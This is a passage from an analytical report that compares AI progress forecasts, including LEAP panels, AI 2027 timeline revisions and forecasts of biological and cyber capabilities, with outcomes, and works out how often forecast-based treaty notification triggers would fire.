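An outdated starting figure explains only part of this underestimate. The survey form gave $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with total sales for 2025. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were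 too vague to classify.

The same people expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They had mixed success predicting the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its own models.

The respondents' general optimism about AI seems to have done little harm to their benchmark forecasts. Respondents who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others, but were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though chance could explain the difference. One year of fairly fast progress can't show how such a crowd would do in a slow year. The organisers have since opened a survey for 2026.

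### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. At the launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to represent the US population.

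Each round of questions, which the institute calls a wave, has a theme such as robotics, security or the economy. Panelists give forecasts and explain their reasoning in writing. The eighth wave opened in April 2026, ten months after the launch, so waves have opened a little less than once a month.

Unlike the main AI Impacts surveys, LEAP can track how the same people's views change. In the first and eighth waves, panelists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individuals, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than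 one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

An official panel might not need careful quotas for each profession. In the first three waves, the institute compared forecasts from its four expert groups in pairs on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, against about 20 expected by chance. Economists, for example, were not consistently more sceptical than people from the industry.

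### Near-term forecasts and early results

In the fourth wave, in late 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the best score for 2026 must now be at least 33%, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

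The test has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely when the best result of many systems counts. The reader added that the previous four leaders had each solved one problem, but three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI systems could already do. The forecast was probably too low, but the evidence for that is weaker than a jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

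In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, an estimate of the length of software task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. At 80% success, the longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in 2026, the record was very likely to pass all three medians.

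The experts' forecasts for later years look even lower. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, against 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to 8 hours each takes about 1.2 doublings, but the experts expected the first increase to take eight months and the second three or four years. Medians from separate questions may not fit together exactly, but a difference this large suggests that many panelists followed the recent trend for 2026 and then expected it to slow sharply.

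The outcome has also become harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR has now added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The panel made its forecasts before that change. Unless the question's rules specify which set of tasks counts, two honest judges could reach different results for the end of 2026.

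### General AI and mathematics

In the same wave, panelists estimated when AGI would arrive. The institute defined it as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

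The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is only a rough calculation because they come from separate answers. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

Panelists had also forecast whether AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, the most optimistic quarter at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter no more than 30%. In November 2026 the US magazine Mother Jones reported that one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of the company's model Claude. If other mathematicians accept the proof, the question will resolve about 14 years early. Even then, a 60% forecast for 2040 would not be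 enough to class the result as an extreme surprise without a forecast for 2026 as well.

### When a forecast is not a probability

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The institute initially published these figures as the chances of the two scenarios.

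Critics objected in November 2025 that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid and a 70% chance that nobody will, while another is certain that 30% will choose "rapid". Both should answer 30%, but only the first sees any chance of a clear verdict for rapid progress. A treaty that required notice of anything with a forecast probability below 10% could not use their answers.

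Within weeks, the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. A coauthor still defended the question itself because, like reciprocal scoring, it can be used to reward forecasts where no objective answer exists.

The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on a panel vote, but it avoids the confusion because panelists gave the probability that more than half would agree. The institute has planned waves only until 2028, so someone would have to reassemble the panel at the end of 2030 to settle the scenario question.

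Critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Metaculus forecasters did not expect household robots that can do various chores until mid-2032. People who expected less progress could only choose "slow" as the closest match. The institute's author replied that panelists understood this, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree that much about what AI can do today, their forecasts may differ partly because they interpret the same words differently.

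### AI 2027 and the limits of correction

Forecasts can also overestimate AI progress. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In November 2026 METR found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and its staff judged that none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed was useful, according to Newsroom America.

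*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The group soon came to think that this was too early. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, in large part because the group lowered its estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before full automation.

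*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecast dates earlier again. It explained that new models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizon, and it shortened the estimated doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding fell from three years to one. That revision changed the threshold, not the measured progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

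The table shows their median dates for three milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-expert AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
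|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | top-expert AI | 2033 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | top-expert AI | 2035 |
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | both | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

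### Revisions after METR's report on Anthropic

The main evidence behind the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores, had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

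Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast in total and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them. The 1.7 figure also put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If METR is right, Lifland and colleagues had lowered their estimate of early speed-ups in December 2025, shortly before those speed-ups became large.

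They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert AI before 2028. The definition of top-expert AI resembles the one LEAP used for AGI, but LEAP's experts, answering six months earlier, gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it would arrive this century. LEAP's definition also required low cost, commercial release and the agreement of a panel, which could delay the date somewhat but hardly by decades.

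Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 from a straight-line extension of recent progress, and mid-2028 from extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Those runs were very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion, so there is little basis for trusting that median.

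The size of the surprise also depends on a very uncertain measurement. If the true acceleration were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.24. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi's blog post on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

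Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

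OpenAI's figures from the same month point to slower change. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Forecasters could therefore reasonably have revised their dates by very different amounts depending on whether they watched Anthropic or OpenAI.

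thezvi took METR's findings seriously but did not move as far as the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default. He also thinks many of the revisions came months late, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described their own acceleration. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its model Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and later one of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. A panel that forecast in August would have had neither figure, while one that closed in early November could have read both.

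## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Governments would care more about whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or operate beyond human control than about its scores in mathematics and programming. Forecasters have answered far fewer questions about these dangerous capabilities, and they have erred in both directions. In biology, they underestimated how well AI would do on a test of laboratory knowledge, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in an actual laboratory.

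### A virology test

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute described 13 capabilities that AI might develop and asked participants when they expected each one and how it would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

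One of the 13 was matching a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The institute set the bar at the best of five teams, and most participants expected AI to reach it after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that bar. According to TIME, participants had not known that SecureBio was running such tests.

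The institute's summary does not give the probability that participants assigned to 2025, which is needed to tell whether a trigger at the 95th percentile would have fired. As a rough calculation, suppose a forecaster in mid-January 2025 gave the threshold an even chance of being crossed by the end of 2030, with the same chance each month until it was crossed. She would have put the chance at about 3% within three months and about 10% by the end of 2025. Most participants expected a later date, so the result was probably very surprising to them, but not unthinkable.

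Part of the error may have come from misjudging what AI could already do, rather than how fast it would improve. Nobody had published a comparison between AI and teams of virologists, so participants had no current score to extrapolate from. This will often happen with dangerous capabilities, because testers have reasons to keep their results private. A government would then be comparing a secret result with a forecast by people who did not know what AI could already do.

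The institute also thinks AI has probably met a second of its 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. It is too soon to judge the forecasters by the two conditions met earlier than forecast, because their other forecasts may still prove right. The same applies to Metaculus's early "when" questions.

### What the experts would do if told

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The experts gave both estimates in the same survey, before any of them had heard about o3, so the increase is their response to a hypothetical result. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same people again to see whether they had changed their estimates as they said they would. It does not appear to have published the answers.

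The hypothetical increase also combines two effects. An expert may think that a model with such knowledge makes an attack easier. She may also reason that if AI could do this by early 2026, the date in the scenario, it must be improving faster than she had assumed and would soon gain other dangerous abilities.

Safeguards changed the experts' estimates about as much as capabilities did. The median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A notice that reported only a model's capabilities would therefore leave out much of what these experts would need to judge the danger.

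### Help in the laboratory

In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts that 77 people made before the results were known.

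| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 5.2% and the forecasts. Even if the true rate had been 16%, the superforecasters' median forecast, a group of 77 novices would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

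The superforecasters came closest, although their forecasts of AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament had been less accurate than the experts'. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the sample of forecasters at random, the order of the three groups stayed the same a little more than 75% of the time.

The virologists did worst, but mostly because they expected too much of novices with or without AI. Their medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that they would double it. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers who ran the trial later estimated from pooled data that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists came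 closest to that estimate. The best group of forecasters for a treaty could therefore depend on whether they are asked to predict how much AI helps or how many people will succeed.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty kept the same estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. People who are badly wrong about a capability may therefore barely revise their view of the danger, which is a reason to doubt the hypothetical fivefold increase in the virology study.

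The forecasters also predicted the result of repeating the trial. Their median forecast for novices with language models was a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range seems to describe how much the forecasters' answers differed. If so, it would be a very poor trigger for judging a result unexpected, because one more success in a group of 77 adds 1.3 points, and if the true rate were 7%, chance alone would typically move the result by about 3 points.

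### OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest's survey for 2025 used the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents gave the chance that it would report a higher level in each area by the end of 2025, judged before any safeguards were applied. The table shows the median forecasts and outcomes that Epoch AI reports.

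| Risk area | Change in level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | none, because OpenAI removed the category |

If the three resolved questions were independent and the forecast probabilities were right, all three changes would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the forecasts were too low. A rule requiring notice of any change with a forecast probability below 10% would not have applied to any of them.

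The 30% forecast was the least accurate of the three. Under OpenAI's framework, a model could reach the high level by either enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a known type of threat. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent anything novel and doubted that they could give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were right about novel threats, but judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the condition for helping non-experts. Some respondents may also have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a high level, though that would have applied equally to the other areas.

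Active Site's trial makes this outcome harder to interpret. The respondents who doubted that AI would help non-experts were wrong about OpenAI's 2025 rating, but in the laboratory, novices with language models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, which are older than GPT-5.2, and the framework's wording does not require that novices succeed in a laboratory.

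### When the company changes the question

OpenAI's rating resolved these questions, so the forecasters were partly predicting a company's decision. OpenAI also controlled the categories, and in April 2025 it replaced the framework with one that tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, an update by the survey's organisers that May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explained that the cybersecurity and autonomy questions were already settled because OpenAI had rated Deep Research medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini medium for autonomy. If o3-mini had come out a few months later, the autonomy question might have lapsed, as the persuasion question did.

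The organisers said in the same update that they would resolve the biological question as ambiguous because the new framework tracked the risk differently, but the final results counted it as a yes. Metaculus had copied the question, and its page, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), showed a 40% chance when nine people had forecast it. A later version of the page showed 10% and no resolution. OpenAI had by then warned that its models were close to the high level, so part of the fall may reflect doubt about how the question would be resolved.

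With only three questions, the disputed resolution strongly affects how skilled the crowd looks. If all three count, the median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which average 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. If the biological question is dropped, as the organisers first intended, the average is a respectable 0.14.

Two standards can also give different results for the same model. In April 2025, o3 matched the top team on the virology test, and OpenAI stated that the model did not reach the company's high level for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI had found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. A treaty based on the test score could have required a notice about o3, while one based on OpenAI's rating would not have.

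Drafters could reduce these problems by writing the original definition of each level into the treaty and appointing an outside judge to apply it. The judge would still need access to the company's evidence. A question about a public test avoids the need for that evidence, but then the drafters have to establish how the score relates to danger.

### Hacking and autonomy

The cybersecurity record is about as thin. Besides OpenAI's rating, it includes AI Digest's question about Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking contest tasks. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Respondents had been told that the best score so far was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If the median respondent had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%, the forecast would have been 72%, which would have halved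 the error.

Anthropic also measured the final score itself. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, it ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, and its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of them. With the missing task, the score would have been either 80% or 82.5%. The difference does not matter here, but it would if a trigger were set at 81%.

There is slightly more data on autonomy because METR's time horizon is a public measure of it. LEAP's forecasts of that measure for the end of 2026 already look too low. But finishing long software tasks is only one part of operating beyond human control. A model would also need to be inclined to operate that way, or someone would have to instruct it to.

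### From a score to a harm

Translating a test score into an estimate of danger depends heavily on judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers one method, which combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It estimates that if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with an expected 10,000 additional deaths a year. That implies about two million deaths in an average epidemic. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

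No one can check such figures against experience soon enough to be useful. Suppose one group puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic slightly favours the lower figure, by a factor of 0.997/0.985, so it would take about 57 such years for the evidence to favour it two to one. A scoring rule could not distinguish the groups before the treaty was obsolete.

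The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed LEAP panelists in May and June 2026 about more frequent harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. A duty to notify that relied on this question would begin only after the harm had occurred.

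Cybercrime losses are measured every year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion to the FBI for 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, so even the rapid-progress forecast implies slower growth. The panel will have to decide which scenario came true before anyone can score the forecasts. Losses also depend on how many victims report them and how well banks stop fraud, so a jump would be weak evidence of a new AI capability.

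The panel's question about government action has already come close to a disputed resolution. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both, so the institute ruled that the suspension did not count. If the question had covered restrictions on any advanced model, released or not, it would have resolved within days, and the experts' forecasts would have looked far too late.

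## How often a forecast that runs low would sound the alarm

Outside forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high. If that continues, a rule requiring notice of unexpected gains might apply to almost every gain, and governments would soon ignore the notices. Whether this happens depends mostly on where the trigger is set. If it is set at the forecast's median, even moderately low forecasts would set off an alarm for most gains. At the 95th percentile, an alarm would sound for nine gains in ten only if the forecasts were too low by about three standard deviations.

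### A formula for the alarm rate

Suppose a crowd's forecast for a benchmark score is a bell curve with median m and standard deviation s, the forecast spread. Suppose actual results also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ, the true spread, and a centre b points above m, so the crowd underpredicts by b points on average.

On a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the crowd's 95th percentile is m + 1.645s. The results centre on m + b, which puts the trigger 1.645s − b points above their centre. Dividing by σ converts this distance into true spreads. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre, then

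alarm rate = 1 − Φ((1.645s − b)/σ)

For example, if the median is 60 and both spreads are 10 points, the trigger is at about 76.5. If results actually centre on 70, the trigger is only 6.5 points above their centre, so 26% of results exceed it.

| Underprediction b | Median trigger | 95th percentile, correct width (s = σ) | 95th percentile, half the correct width | 95th percentile, 1.5 times the correct width |
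|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 13% | 37% | 2% |
| σ | 84% | 26% | 57% | 7% |
| 2σ | 98% | 64% | 88% | 32% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 91% | 99% | 70% |

Overconfidence can trigger the alarm as often as bias does. An unbiased forecast with half the correct width triggers it 21% of the time, the same rate as a forecast of the correct width that is too low by about 0.8σ. Overconfidence is a realistic danger, since Steinhardt (2023) observes in *AI forecasting two years in* that most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

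A forecast that is too wide sounds the alarm less often. If it is too low by σ but also 1.5 times too wide, it sounds the alarm only 7% of the time, close to the rate for a well-calibrated forecast. Negotiators who checked only the number of alarms could mistake it for a good forecast.

The formula also works for the trigger that fires when a gain is more than 1.5 times the forecast gain. Its threshold is half the forecast gain above the median. If the crowd expects a gain of 2σ, the threshold is one true spread above the median, and the trigger fires on 16% of results when the forecast has no bias, 50% when b is σ and 84% when b is 2σ. If the crowd expects hardly any gain, the rule is almost the same as a median trigger.

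Setting the trigger at a higher percentile produces fewer alarms but makes the alarm rate proportionally more sensitive to bias. If the forecast runs low by σ, the alarm rate rises about fivefold at the 95th percentile, from 5% to 26%, and about ninefold at the 99th, from 1% to 9%.

### Many benchmarks at once

A government would probably track many benchmarks. With 20 independent questions, each with a 5% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a treaty required 20 such checks a year, they would produce at least one notice in about two years out of three, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

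Unbiased forecasts would set off an average of one alarm a year. The average would rise to about 2.5 if the forecasts were too low by half the true spread (σ), 5 if they were too low by σ, and 13 if by 2σ.

The parties could keep the yearly chance of any alarm at 5% by moving every trigger to about the 99.7th percentile. If the forecasts were then too low by σ, that chance would rise to about 52%. But forecasters rarely have enough evidence to estimate the 99.7th percentile reliably, so the triggers would depend on the least trustworthy part of the forecast.

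Benchmark results are not independent, because one new model can raise many scores on the same day. This doesn't change the average number of alarms, but it makes them cluster. Under a treaty, there might be no notices for several years and then a dozen in a week, all about the same model. Counting alarms by model instead of by benchmark would make the notices easier to interpret.

### How large the bias has been

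The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed gives the best estimate of b, because it had 32 resolved questions about benchmark scores. The forecasts closed between four months and almost two years before the results. The table compares the number of results above each of three possible triggers with the number the formula predicts when the forecast has the correct width.

| Trigger | Results above it | Expected with no bias | Expected with b = 0.5σ |
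|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 22 | 16 | 22 |
| 90th percentile | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 95th percentile | 3, and a fourth almost exactly on it | 2 | 4 |

Forecasts that run low by about half the true spread fit these counts well. A trigger at the 95th percentile would then fire on roughly one gain in eight, more than twice the intended rate.

The fit is worse at the bottom of the distribution, where three results fell below almost everything the crowd thought possible. A simple upward shift cannot explain them. Two of them were on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the result was the lowest value the question allowed. The 32 questions also provide less information than 32 independent questions would, because many ask about the same benchmark at different dates.

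The 2022 tournament suggests a larger bias. Its superforecasters on average gave a 9.7% probability to at least as much AI progress as occurred. If their forecasts had the correct width, the formula's assumptions make that average equal to Φ(−b/(σ√2)), so b is about 1.8σ and the alarm rate is 58%. The experts' average of 24.6% gives a b of about σ and an alarm rate of 25%. But these estimates rest on four closely related questions, at most one of which would have set off the trigger.

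### Seven gains against their forecasts

Several well-known forecasts had no published 95th percentile, so the table instead shows the ratio of the actual gain to the forecast gain. It covers MATH and MMLU in the first year of the Hypermind contest, and the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for 2025.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Ratio | Score needed for the 1.5-times trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
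| MATH, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 | 15.6% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 2.4 | 60.8% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 75.5% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 77.8% |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 59% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 104.5% |

A median trigger fires on six of the seven, including FrontierMath, where the result exceeded the forecast by less than a point. The 1.5-times trigger fires on three. It could not have fired on SWE-bench Verified because it required a score of 104.5%, above the maximum of 100%.

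Seven hand-picked cases cannot establish an alarm rate. MATH and MMLU are well known partly because the forecasts for them were so far off, and the same contest included two image and video benchmarks for which the forecast errors were much smaller. The other five benchmarks are all from 2025 and were forecast by a single crowd.

The ratios also depend on the starting score. The MMLU starting score comes from one participant's record, and a starting score of 44% would lower that ratio from 2.4 to 1.8. For SWE-bench Verified, using the newer starting score of 71.7% lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. Neither change affects which triggers fire, but a similar change could if a ratio were closer to a trigger's threshold.

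For some measures, the size of a gain depends on how it is counted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A gain 1.5 times as large would take the horizon to about 4.4 hours if counted in hours, or about 5.1 hours if counted in doublings, which is how researchers usually describe the trend. A result of 4.7 hours would therefore require a notice only if the gain were counted in hours.

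A percentile trigger would have gone off much less often in 2025 than either of the others. The AI Futures Project explains that the survey's overall forecast was the median of the respondents' medians, so it had no 95th percentile. But some respondents also gave a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Epoch AI reports that these ranges contained the result 70% of the time for Cybench, 77% for FrontierMath and 86% or 87% for each of the other three benchmarks.

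Those figures imply that a trigger at the 90th percentile would not have fired, if the top of each range is that respondent's 90th percentile and the trigger is the median of those tops. Such a trigger fires only if more than half of the tops are below the result. On Cybench at most 30% were, and the same reasoning applies to the other four, though the OSWorld share is less certain because it may predate Epoch AI's correction of that result. A trigger at the 95th percentile would have been even less likely to fire.

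The ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, almost exactly as often as they should. But all the respondents forecast the same five results, so this may reflect how 2025 turned out as much as their skill.

Of the same seven gains, six count as unexpected with the median trigger, three with the 1.5-times trigger, and probably only the two from 2022 with the 95th-percentile trigger. The 95th-percentile trigger would therefore probably not fire on Cybench, and a government might well want to know about a 47-point gain in hacking ability when the crowd expected 27. But many respondents had allowed for a gain that large, and a percentile trigger is not supposed to fire when that happens.

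### Measuring each miss against past misses

When a forecast's stated range is too wide or too narrow, the size of past errors can replace it. Economists often do this with new figures on jobs or inflation. They subtract the forecast from the published figure and divide by the standard deviation of past errors, which puts surprises in both on the same scale.

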